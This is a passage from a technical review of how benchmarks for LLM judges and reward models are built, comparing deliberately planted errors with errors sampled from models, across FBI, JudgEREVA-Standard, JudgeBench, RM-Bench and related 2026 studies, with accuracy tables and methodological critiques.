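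The team concluded that judges missed more than half of the errors on average. The scoring rules explain part of this miss rate. When comparing two answers, a judge could declare a tie, and an error counted as detected only if the judge chose the original in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo, given detailed rules and told which quality to look for, detected the error in 50% of the pairs. It declared a tie on 21%, changed its verdict with the order on 25%, and chose the damaged answer both times on only 4%, so most of its failures came from not distinguishing the answers rather than from preferring the damaged one. Counting ties and changed verdicts as half right would raise its score to 73%.

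Most of the exceptions come from a single category. GPT-4-Turbo chose the damaged answer both times in 71 cases, and in 65 of them the planted error was a new assumption about what the prompt meant. The category has only 81 pairs, so a strong judge preferred the supposedly worse answer in 80% of them. Either these errors are unusually tempting or many of them are improvements. The second explanation is worth checking, because stating an assumption is often sensible when a prompt is vague.

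GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate under the same instructions varied widely across the remaining categories. It missed 27% of facts turned into their opposites, 40% of altered numbers, 87% of removed facts and 93% of spelling errors, though calling two long answers equal despite a typo is defensible.

On factual prompts, GPT-4-Turbo missed 65% of the removed facts when asked only to compare the answers and explain its choice, and 93% when told to focus on hallucination, meaning made-up content. Deleting a fact doesn't make anything up, so the instruction pointed the judge at the wrong kind of error. Telling a judge what to look for can therefore make it miss other errors.

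Doddapaneni and colleagues also had judges score one answer at a time. In one version of this test, GPT-4-Turbo failed to lower its score for 904 errors, although its explanation mentioned a mistake in 140 of these cases. In those 140 cases, it either treated the mistake as unimportant or failed to reflect it in the score. Hiding the error better would not have made for a harder test of either failure, because both occur after the model has detected a mistake.

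GPT-4-Turbo did much better with the original answer as a reference, giving full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. Llama-3-70B gave full marks to only 1% of them, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites, so much of its apparent success came from rarely giving full marks to any answer. Without the harmless rewrites, it would have seemed the best judge in the comparison.

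### JudgEREVA-Standard

By 2026, most judges could easily spot errors planted in short answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built JudgEREVA-Standard from 2,092 existing questions on medicine, law, science, logic, mathematics and common misconceptions. Most came with a short correct answer, which GPT-4o expanded into an explanation of three to five sentences. GPT-4o then wrote a flawed version of each answer with one of four types of error: an unsupported claim, a reversed logical relation, a qualified statement made absolute, or a missing condition, such as which patients should not take a drug. Each type has 523 pairs.

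In a separate call, GPT-4o rated each error's subtlety from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that only an expert would spot it. If the rating was below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. After that, 431 pairs were still rated below 4, 254 of them omissions. One team member read all 431 and confirmed that each contained the intended error, and the team kept them.

This check covered the pairs that needed it least. The other 1,661 passed on GPT-4o's rating alone, and a change that is hard to notice is also more likely to be harmless. The originals may also contain mistakes, because the source datasets supply only the correct answer to each multiple-choice question, and GPT-4o wrote the explanation around it. A judge that correctly rejects an original because of a mistake in that explanation would lose a point.

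Each judge had to choose one answer, with no option of a tie. These are the averaged accuracies on the full set, in percent:

| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
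| GPT-4o | 80 | 95 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 88 | 94 | 95 |

Of the 28 scores, 23 are above 90%, and none of these judges was among the strongest models by the end of 2026. The judges' scores on the overclaims hardly differ. Li and colleagues therefore also made two harder subsets, one by keeping only pairs that at least one judge got wrong.

GPT-4o's subtlety ratings did little to identify those harder pairs. The rank correlation between rated subtlety and the judges' success was −0.115, where −1 would mean that success always fell as subtlety rose. Li and colleagues write that subtlety "predicts" difficulty, and with 2,092 pairs the correlation is statistically significant, but the two rankings share only about 1% of their variance. A strong correlation was less likely because neither the ratings nor the judges' success varied much. About four in five errors were rated at least 4,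 and when the better answer came first, all seven judges were right on 88% of the pairs. Still, asking a model whether its own error is subtle is not enough to find difficult pairs.

### Why the best fact-checkers did worst on omissions

Of the seven judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores highest on invented facts and lowest on omissions, and GPT-4o-mini is close to the reverse. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.86. This may reflect a trade-off between detecting false statements and detecting missing ones, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that.

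The evidence for that is thin. Six of the seven judges scored between 92% and 95% on omissions, which is too close to rank them with confidence on 523 pairs, and a rank correlation treats a one-point gap the same as a ten-point gap. Only Sonnet 4.5 scored clearly lower. When Li and colleagues had a second model write the errors for a sample, the ranking on omissions changed, although Sonnet 4.5 again came last.

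Length could produce the same pattern. Deleting a condition makes the worse answer shorter, while adding an unsupported claim makes it longer. A judge that favors long answers would do well on omissions and badly on invented facts without checking anything. The judges' other results fit this explanation. Li and colleagues also padded the worse answers to about twice their length. Sonnet 4.5 was right on both the plain and the padded version for 93% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini for 51%. Judges that resisted padding tended to do well on invented facts (a rank correlation of 0.96) and badly on omissions (−0.75).

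It might also explain why omissions look so easy to detect here, when GPT-4-Turbo missed most of the removed facts in FBI. A judge in FBI could declare a tie if it found no important difference, but in JudgEREVA-Standard it has to choose, and would probably pick the answer that looks more complete. Some of Sonnet 4.5's mistakes may be defensible if the reader didn't need the missing condition, just as someone asking only about 1900 doesn't need the 400-year exception to the leap-year rule. To separate these explanations, a builder could replace the deleted condition with a neutral phrase of the same length and see whether the scores change.

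### The Judge Reliability Harness

Planted errors can also test judges that assess one answer at a time. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library from the RAND Corporation that generates such tests from a user's own benchmark. In its label-flip test, a model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the scoring rules or deserves the opposite verdict, while keeping the topic and overall structure. A second model checks the result, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it. Other tests change only the layout, wording or length, so the judge's verdict should stay the same.

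Dev and colleagues tested four judges on two benchmarks of harmful requests. The judges gave the new, correct verdict on an average of 63% of flipped answers from HarmBench and 50% from FORTRESS, where individual judges ranged from 30% to 70%. These are poor results for changes that were supposed to be clear, but the team used only about ten answers from each benchmark. Five right out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%, so the figures are weak evidence of which judge is better. The reviewers accepted the rewrites for both benchmarks without edits, so either the judges missed clear violations or the reviewers were too generous.

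The library can also plant rule violations in the record of an AI agent's task. One model plans the changes, another makes them, and a third keeps a running summary so that later messages fit the earlier edits. On 16 records with planted violations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrongly rejected 4 of 16 records that the editing models had changed to comply with the rules, while the other judges each rejected 1. Its high detection rate partly reflected a tendency to find fault, as Llama-3-70B's did in FBI.

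People had to correct 14 of the 16 damaged records before use, but only 2 of the 16 improved ones. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training, which made GPT-4o, the model that edited the records, less likely to write violations. A generator's refusals can leave a test with weak or missing errors in the area it is meant to cover.

### How planting goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to plant an error that is too obvious. In one example of a wrong name, FBI replaces Poland with London. A judge could reject many sentences edited this way just because a city appears where a country belongs. If Hungary replaced Poland instead, the judge would need to know the fact. In the leap-year sentence, "divisible by 200" works better than "divisible by 7" because it looks like a rule someone might half remember.

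At the other extreme, the change may do no harm. The builder can check for this by writing down who would be misled and how. The invented rule would mislead someone who then asked about 1800, and the overclaim would mislead someone asking about 2000. It is hard to name anyone who would be misled by "because 1900 is divisible by 100", except a reader who wanted the full rule. If the builder cannot name a consequence, the pair has no justified gold label.

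An edit can also contradict something elsewhere in the answer. Suppose the original reads, "No, 1900 was not a leap year, so February had 28 days." If a model changes only the first part to "Yes, 1900 was a leap year", the answer contradicts itself, and the judge can find the error without knowing the calendar rule. It is usually better to change 28 to 29 as well. This takes a second edit, but both edits follow from one false belief, and "minimal" should refer to the number of mistakes, not strictly the number of words changed.

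However, a contradiction doesn't always make an error easy to catch. In one FBI category, GPT-4-Turbo changed only the final result of a correct solution, so the working above it still led to the right answer. As a judge, it missed 34% of these errors, compared with 27% of ordinary calculation errors. A builder may want to keep some contradictions to test whether judges read the whole answer, but should label them separately from errors that require outside knowledge to detect.

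A less often discussed risk is that the edit corrects an existing error by accident. Suppose an original answer explains the leap year rule properly but wrongly adds that the next century leap year after 2000 is 2200. A model told to alter a number might change 2200 to 2400, which is right. The gold label would then be on the answer with the mistake. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked a quarter of their original answers and found them mostly correct. They add that the quality of the originals is not critical, because they only compare each answer with its damaged copy. That reasoning holds when an edit adds a new error to an imperfect answer, but not when it repairs an old one. Verifying the whole original answer before editing it removes the problem.

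Finally, the edit may change other things too. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, generate pairs for training judges. One model writes a counterpart that should receive the opposite label, and another must confirm the label in both orders of presentation. With retries, between 85% and 99% of items yielded an accepted pair, depending on the criterion. Training on these pairs raised a small judge's average score from 87.9 to 90.4. Zangooei and colleagues describe the two answers in a pair as differing only in whether they meet the criterion, but in their example about picking pockets, one answer gives 33 words of crude instructions and the other is a 48-word refusal that offers safety advice. The pair has the right label and may be good for training, but as a test it would not show whether a judge had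 recognised the harmful content or only the familiar wording of a refusal.

Confirming the label and confirming that nothing else changed are therefore separate checks. A person can do the second quickly with a program that highlights every altered word. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models to tell original text from revised text. A builder can similarly train a small model on the answers from a set of minimal pairs, without the prompts. If the model can pick out the damaged answers, the edits may have left a trace in the writing that a judge could use too. The model may also have recognised some of the false facts, so the builder still has to read the pairs it got right.

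## Sampling a right and a wrong answer from the same strong model

A benchmark builder can give a strong model hard questions and collect the mistakes it makes while trying to answer correctly. These errors come with the reasoning that led to them, and unlike planted errors, they don't require the builder to decide in advance what a mistake should look like or to disguise it. JudgeBench (Tan et al., 2024) consists entirely of pairs collected this way.

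### From exam questions to pairs

The builder needs questions with an answer key, or programming problems with automatic tests. One strong model answers each question several times, and the answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A program then grades them. The builder drops every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, the builder pairs a right answer with a wrong one and uses the grades as the gold label.

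One example question from Tan and colleagues asks how many bits a noisy channel can carry when its output has an average power of 2 and the noise has a power of 1. The formula is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the signal power and N is the noise power. The output includes both signal and noise, so S is 2 − 1 = 1 and the right answer is 0.5 bits. The wrong answer treats the whole output power as signal and arrives at 0.79 bits. Both answers use the right kind of formula, work through it in order and end with a definite figure, so to tell them apart a judge has to realise that the noise must be subtracted first.

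The leap-year question would never make it into such a set, because a strong model gets it right every time. The procedure only works on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore started from question sets that were difficult in 2024, and used GPT-4o to write all the answers:

| Category | Pairs | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro: college-level exam questions with up to ten options |
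| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench: logic puzzles and similar tasks |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench: competition problems |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench: programming contest problems |

For the knowledge pairs, the team drew 100 questions from each of 14 subjects and collected five answers to each. Only 347 of the 1,400 questions produced both right and wrong answers. The team then kept 11 pairs per subject.

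The full set has only 350 pairs, and in the coding category a single pair is worth 2.4 percentage points. To see whether size mattered, the team expanded the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770 and retested six judges. Their ranking stayed the same, although GPT-4o's score fell from 50.6% to 46.5%. The set is large enough to rank judges whose scores are far apart, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one judge is better.

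### Why one model writes both answers

Tan and colleagues took both answers from one model, because pairing answers from two models would bring back the obvious mistakes and differences in style that reveal the right answer in random pairs. Using one model also means that any bias a judge has toward its own model's text applies equally to both answers.

The right answers averaged 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the wrong ones 561, but lengths often differed within a pair. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that the two answers were within about 15% of each other in length in only 169 of the 350 pairs. In the other pairs, the right answer was longer half the time, so always choosing the longer answer would not help a judge.

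Another check is to try a judge that can't follow an argument. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested one that relies on embedding similarity, and it scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, which is indistinguishable from guessing. This is weak evidence that the pairs contain few surface cues, because the same judge was also close to chance on another benchmark and may just be bad at finding cues.

The drawback of using one generator is that the choice of questions depends partly on that model. Every question in JudgeBench was difficult for GPT-4o, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge because some of the questions may have been easy for other models.

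### Right answers that fail the check

The MMLU-Pro prompts told the model to finish by writing its chosen letter five times, so that a program could find it. One question asked which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right. GPT-4o correctly chose option I, the left lateral pterygoid, but wrote "IIIIi", with the last letter in lower case. The program searched for five capitals, so it marked the answer wrong.

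Suppose a builder had paired this answer with one that ended in "IIIII". Both would name the same muscle, so a judge's only reason to prefer either would be the typing error. It could notice the error without knowing any anatomy, and if it ignored the error, it would have to guess.

Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the second language model to catch these cases. They gave it the question, the answer and the correct option, so it only had to report whether the answer had selected that option. The team also read the discarded answers and confirmed that formatting was the cause.

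The two checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers to the MMLU-Pro questions, which leaves about 160 disagreements among 7,000 answers. Grading mistakes can make up a much larger share of the finished pairs than of the original answers, because the procedure selects questions whose answers received different grades. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly all five times, the question should be dropped. But if a formatting slip causes one of those answers to be marked incorrect, the question stays in.

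Neither check examines the reasoning, so a lucky guess still counts as the better answer. On a question with ten options, a random guess is right one time in ten. The team describes the second check only for the MMLU-Pro and LiveBench questions, so the coding labels depend on the contest tests, which can miss a bug that appears only on an untested input.

### How the scores are counted

Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It scores a point if it chooses the right answer both times, or chooses it once and declares a tie the other time. It gets nothing for two ties or for changing its choice when the order changes.

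Tan and colleagues compare the results with a guessing score of 50%. A judge with no idea which answer was right would get this score if it always picked the same answer in both orders. The figure is too high for most judges, because guessing separately in each order gives only 25%. This explains how several judges in the original test scored far below 50%. PandaLM, an early judge with seven billion parameters, scored 13.1%, largely because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

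The rule also complicates comparisons with reward models, whose scores don't depend on the order of the answers. An eight-billion-parameter judge from Skywork scored 53.4%, while a Skywork reward model of the same size scored 62.3%. But the judge changed its verdict with the order on 18.9% of pairs. Counting those pairs as half right raises its accuracy to 62.9%, which eliminates the gap. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally outperform judges, but at least some of that advantage comes from the scoring rule.

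### From 51% to 95%

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a prompt that asked only for a choice. Its score rose to 56.6% with a fuller prompt that told it to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% with the fuller prompt. The next large improvement came from models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini.

By 2026 several judges had gone well beyond these results. Li and colleagues, who built JudgEREVA-Standard, also ran their seven judges on JudgeBench and measured strict both-order accuracy. Li, Miao and colleagues showed each pair once. Subramanian showed each pair in both orders, averaged the probabilities that the judge gave, and took the answer with the higher average. The scoring therefore becomes more lenient further down the table:

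| Judge | Score, % | Scoring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9 | Both orders | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, fuller prompt | 56.6 | Both orders | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | Both orders | Tan and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 75.4 | Both orders | Tan and colleagues |
| o3-mini (high) | 80.9 | Both orders | Tan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | Both orders, strict | Li and colleagues |
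| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | One order | Li, Miao and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1 | One order | Li, Miao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | Averaged probabilities | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | Averaged probabilities | Subramanian |

Some of the rise after Gemini 2.5 Pro may come from the change in scoring, but probably not much. Li, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy differed by less than a point depending on whether the right answer came first or second.

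Newer judges don't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.3% in the test where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.8%, although Sonnet 4.5 did better on the hardest planted errors. The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 64.6% to 78.6% by asking it to explain the topic to a beginner, draft ten verdicts and then review them. The request to explain the topic accounted for 9.4 points of the 14-point gain.

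More elaborate prompting seems to help weak judges most. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers on several weighted criteria and combined the result with an overall score. On a larger set that adds 270 pairs written by Claude, this raised the open model gpt-oss-20b from 69.8% to 77.6%. The much stronger Qwen3.5-35B reached 87.4% with direct scoring and gained nothing from the combined method on the same ten-point scale.

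JudgeBench can no longer rank the best judges. The difference between scores of 93.1% and 94.7% is about six pairs, and some of the judges' remaining mistakes may be label errors. It is still useful for testing cheaper judges and judges that don't reason before answering. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. The best judges score further below 100% on JudgeBench-Pro, a version with misleading features added.

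### Whether a model can judge what it cannot solve

JudgeBench rests on the assumption that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This isn't obvious, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a judge sees the right answer next to the wrong one.

To test the assumption, Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves and compared the results with their scores as judges. Each cell shows the percentage solved, then the percentage judged correctly:

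| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

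(The original table swaps Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics. The order above is the only one that gives whole numbers of questions.)

The two scores are within two points of each other for three of the four models. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that judging and solving are closely linked, but the match is weaker evidence of a link than it looks. A model gets one attempt at solving a question but has to judge the pair correctly in both orders, so the scores are on different scales. GPT-4o's solving score was also bound to be near 50%, because the team kept only questions that it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Above all, a model could solve 60% of the questions and judge 60% of the pairs correctly without much overlap between the two groups.

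In coding, all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of 42 but judged only 27 correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged about as well as independent guessing would. One likely reason is that writing a working program doesn't show you where somebody else's fails. The judge has to trace unfamiliar code and think of an input that breaks it. In mathematics, all four models did better as judges, although Llama's advantage was a single question. A proposed answer to a mathematics problem is often easy to test, for example by substituting it into the original equation.

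Li, Miao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between verdicts a judge can reach just by reading the text and verdicts it has to work out. They tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without writing any reasoning, against GPT-6 Astra. On pairs of programs with visible bugs, both scored at least 99%. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, where the judge has to trace what the program does, JEV scored 21 points lower than GPT-6 Astra. The gap was larger on logic puzzles, where JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 Astra 95.9%.

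Judges in 2024 were therefore weak on coding pairs mostly because they lacked reasoning. At its highest reasoning level, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. It scored only 67.5% on the knowledge pairs, probably because thinking for longer doesn't help much if the model never learned the relevant fact.

### Testing the assumption question by question

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, tested whether models can judge answers to the same questions they can solve. They used a different set of pairs with verifiable answers and looked only at the problems each model had solved. The models still misjudged between 15% and 35% of those pairs. Being able to solve a problem is not enough to judge it correctly, because a model that solves it when asked directly may not work out the solution when asked to compare two answers.

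Lucky guesses account for some of this gap. A model that guesses the right option counts as having solved the question without having the knowledge it needs to judge the answers. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the misjudged share was 44.5% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, and 33.7% on mathematics problems that require a written answer. Guessing rarely works on the mathematics problems, so luck may explain why their share is lower, but it can't explain why that share is still so high.

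A fair comparison of solving and judging also has to account for whether the judged answers are correct. Easy questions tend to get right answers, so a judge that approves almost everything will seem to judge well on the questions it can solve. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) controls for this by measuring the correlation between solving and judging with the correctness of the judged answer held fixed. JudgeBench avoids the problem because every pair contains one right answer and one wrong one.

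The assumption looks strongest when a judge gets help with the solving. Sun and colleagues gave their models the correct answer to each problem, and all of them then judged about 95% of the pairs correctly, however weak they had been before. Subramanian ran a similar test on JudgeBench with 14 models of the same type as JEV. Without help, the models scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. GPT-5.6 then wrote a short reference answer to each question, so the models only had to check whether an answer's conclusion matched it. With these references, eleven of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to GPT-5.6's own score.

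Most of JudgeBench's difficulty therefore comes from solving the questions. A judge that scores low can't be trusted to check hard technical work unaided, but it may still do the job well if someone supplies the answers. A high score may be a poor guide to how a judge would handle essays or advice, where it can't work out a single correct answer and look for it.

A judge can also recognize the better answer to a problem it couldn't solve itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large model compare two answers from a smaller one, only one of which had benefited from a user's feedback. The judge preferred that answer in 87.7% of cases where it could have made the improvement itself and in 72.2% of cases where it couldn't. The assumption is therefore useful for finding pairs that are likely to be hard, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular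 pair will be.

### How the supply of questions runs out

The procedure depends on the generator making mistakes, and better models make fewer of them. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly with probability p, and the builder collects k independent answers. All of them are right with probability pᵏ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of getting at least one of each is therefore

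1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of a right answer | 5 answers | 8 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 41% | 57% | 97% |
| 95% | 23% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 5% | 8% | 28% |

Getting 350 pairs with eight answers per question takes about 353 questions if the model is right half the time. It takes about 1,040 if the model is right 95% of the time, and about 4,500 at 99%.

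Collecting more answers per question yields more pairs from the same questions, but each pair still takes as much sampling. At 99% accuracy, the model makes about one mistake per hundred answers however the builder divides them among questions, so each usable question takes roughly a hundred answers. This may be practical for short exam questions, but much less so when each answer is a long program or a proof.

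The formula applies to a single question, and using a model's average score in place of p overestimates how many questions will yield a pair. For example, a model that always answers half the questions in a set correctly and always gets the other half wrong has an average score of 50%. The formula would predict a pair from almost every question, but the model would produce none. Real models fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 25% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and the figure was 17% when Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

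Grading errors also become more serious as the generator improves. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 1% of right answers because of their formatting. If the model is right half the time, 1,000 answers include 500 real mistakes and 5 right answers marked wrong, so about 1% of the answers marked wrong are right. If the model is right 99% of the time, they include 10 real mistakes and about 10 right answers marked wrong, so about half of the answers marked wrong are right. A second check like the one in JudgeBench is therefore essential with a strong generator, though it is also useful with a weak one.

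Even the genuine pairs may no longer be difficult to judge. A model that answers a question correctly 99 times out of 100 can usually solve it again as a judge and recognise the wrong answer. The assumption behind JudgeBench applies to questions that a model often gets wrong, so it doesn't cover a rare mistake on an easy question.

A weaker generator makes plenty of mistakes, which restores the supply of wrong answers, but a strong judge can solve the questions that the generator got wrong. This has already happened to JudgeBench, whose pairs use mistakes made by a 2024 model. New questions help only if they are harder. A program or an expert must also be able to verify their answers, which becomes more difficult as the questions approach the limit of what anyone can solve.

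## Choosing between errors that models make and errors inserted on purpose

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes for benchmark builders to collect, but builders can insert errors into as many good answers as they like. The available evidence suggests that inserted errors can't simply replace models' own mistakes, because judges don't handle the two equally well, and that the choice between them can affect how good a judge appears to be.

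### What each method offers the builder

Neither method guarantees a correct label. A change inserted on purpose may be harmless. The same problem occurs in mutation testing, where programmers insert small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them, but some altered programs behave exactly like the original. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites studies that put the share of such programs between 4% and 39%.

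When errors are sampled from models, the checker may reject a correct answer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) paired 120 faulty circuit designs, most of them written by language models, with correct designs for the same specification. A design counted as faulty if it failed in simulation. Twelve models then reviewed the designs one at a time. When Mahmud inspected the results, he found that six of the "faulty" designs worked and had failed only because of how the simulator handled timing and start-up. These six designs appeared in 5% of the pairs but accounted for 59 of the 118 faults that the models seemed to have missed.

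Planting errors has a clear advantage when the builder wants to know why a judge gave its verdict. An answer key shows that a solution's result is wrong, but the mistake could be anywhere in the working, and there may be several. With a planted error, the builder knows what it is and where. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses planted errors to test whether judges read the reasoning in mathematical solutions or just look at the answer. It takes 720 correct solutions and damages the reasoning and the final answer separately. If a judge rejects a solution with damaged reasoning but an intact final answer, it must have assessed the reasoning.

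Planting errors also covers more subjects, because it works on essays and advice as well as questions with an answer key. Even where a key exists, planting can produce errors that the key would not reveal. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) inserts a flaw into the reasoning about an image while keeping the final answer right. But builders can only plant errors that they think of or that a model suggests.

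Planted errors also usually take less work to obtain. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, used a model to turn correct Python programs into 12,629 buggy ones. Finding natural errors can take far more work. *HalluPeer* (2026), which studies false claims in scientific peer reviews, drew on 1,161 hand-checked real reviews, which contained 20 such errors, or one for every 58 reviews. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) accepts that natural errors are more valuable, but relies on planted ones because developers can rarely collect enough natural ones. The difference in effort is smaller when answers can be checked against an answer key, since a builder can then sample errors without anyone reading the answers.

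The main argument for sampling is that the errors it produces resemble those a judge will meet in use. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare benchmarks for detecting unsupported statements and warn that planted errors may reflect how they were planted more than how models fail. A model asked for a mistake can write "divisible by 200" at a point it selects, whereas a model that mistakes this for the correct rule will build the rest of its answer around it.

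Sampled errors aren't necessarily representative, though. They come from particular models and from questions that were hard for those models. Belikova and Rykov describe a middle course in which the builder makes mistakes more likely without writing them. One benchmark, PsiloQA, has models answer questions without the text they need. The models make the errors themselves, but the benchmark contains more errors of this kind than ordinary use would produce.

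### JudgEREVA-Standard and JudgeBench rank judges differently

Li and colleagues tested the same seven judges on their planted errors and on JudgeBench's sampled ones. The table gives both-order accuracy in percent:

| Judge | JudgEREVA-Standard (planted) | JudgeBench (sampled) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 | 81.6 |
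| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0 | 35.7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71. The bottom three judges rank the same in both, but among the top four, the two Claude models lead on planted errors and the two Gemini models lead on sampled ones. With only seven judges, the correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.071), so it is weak evidence of how well such rankings agree in general. Still, someone choosing a judge by its score on planted errors would pick Sonnet 4.5, which scores more than 18 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on sampled errors.

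The two benchmarks also cover different subjects, so we cannot safely attribute this reversal to the kind of error. More than half of JudgeBench is logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. JudgEREVA-Standard has no programming, and only 356 of its 2,092 questions are mathematical. Li and colleagues suggest that the ranking changed because JudgeBench emphasises reasoning, mathematics and coding.

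JudgeBench's categories support this explanation. On its knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged accuracy is 6 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's (84.8% against 78.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a point behind Sonnet. On its reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Sonnet by 19 points and Flash leads Sonnet by more than 17. All these errors are sampled, so the difference between sampled and inserted errors cannot explain why the gap grows, but the difference in subject probably can. But subject may not account for the whole reversal, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still leads on knowledge questions.

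Presentation also affects judges' accuracy. The JudgEREVA-Standard scores in the table combine three versions of every pair, one plain, one padded and one with more polished wording. Over all three versions, averaged accuracy is 97% for Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Haiku 4.5, 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the plain pairs alone, all four score between 94% and 96%, and Sonnet is no longer first. Its overall lead therefore comes more from resisting polish and padding than from noticing planted errors.

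### RM-Bench's scores by subject

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of error in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled a right and a wrong answer from GPT-4o, much as JudgeBench does. The benchmark's leading reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, where guessing gives 50%.

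These scores can't show that sampled errors are harder to detect than planted ones, because the kind of error changes with the subject. A reward model that can check facts but not proofs would produce the same pattern even if the errors were all planted or all sampled.

Scores for other reward models in the same test also varied widely by subject. Seven of the top 20 did better on mathematics than on chat, the reverse of the leading model's order. One of them, internlm2-7b-reward, scored 71.4% on mathematics and 49.7% on code. Both sets contain sampled errors, yet the gap of almost 22 points is more than twice the leading model's gap between chat and mathematics. In the detailed versions of the chat answers, the wrong answer is about 16% longer on average, while in mathematics the right and wrong answers are almost equally long. A reward model that favours longer answers would lose points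 on chat for that reason alone.

To isolate the effect of an error's source, a benchmark builder has to keep the task fixed and change only whether the errors are ones a model made naturally or ones that were inserted on purpose. Few studies have done this, and most of them test reviewers that assess one answer at a time rather than judges that compare two.

### Inserted and natural bugs in code

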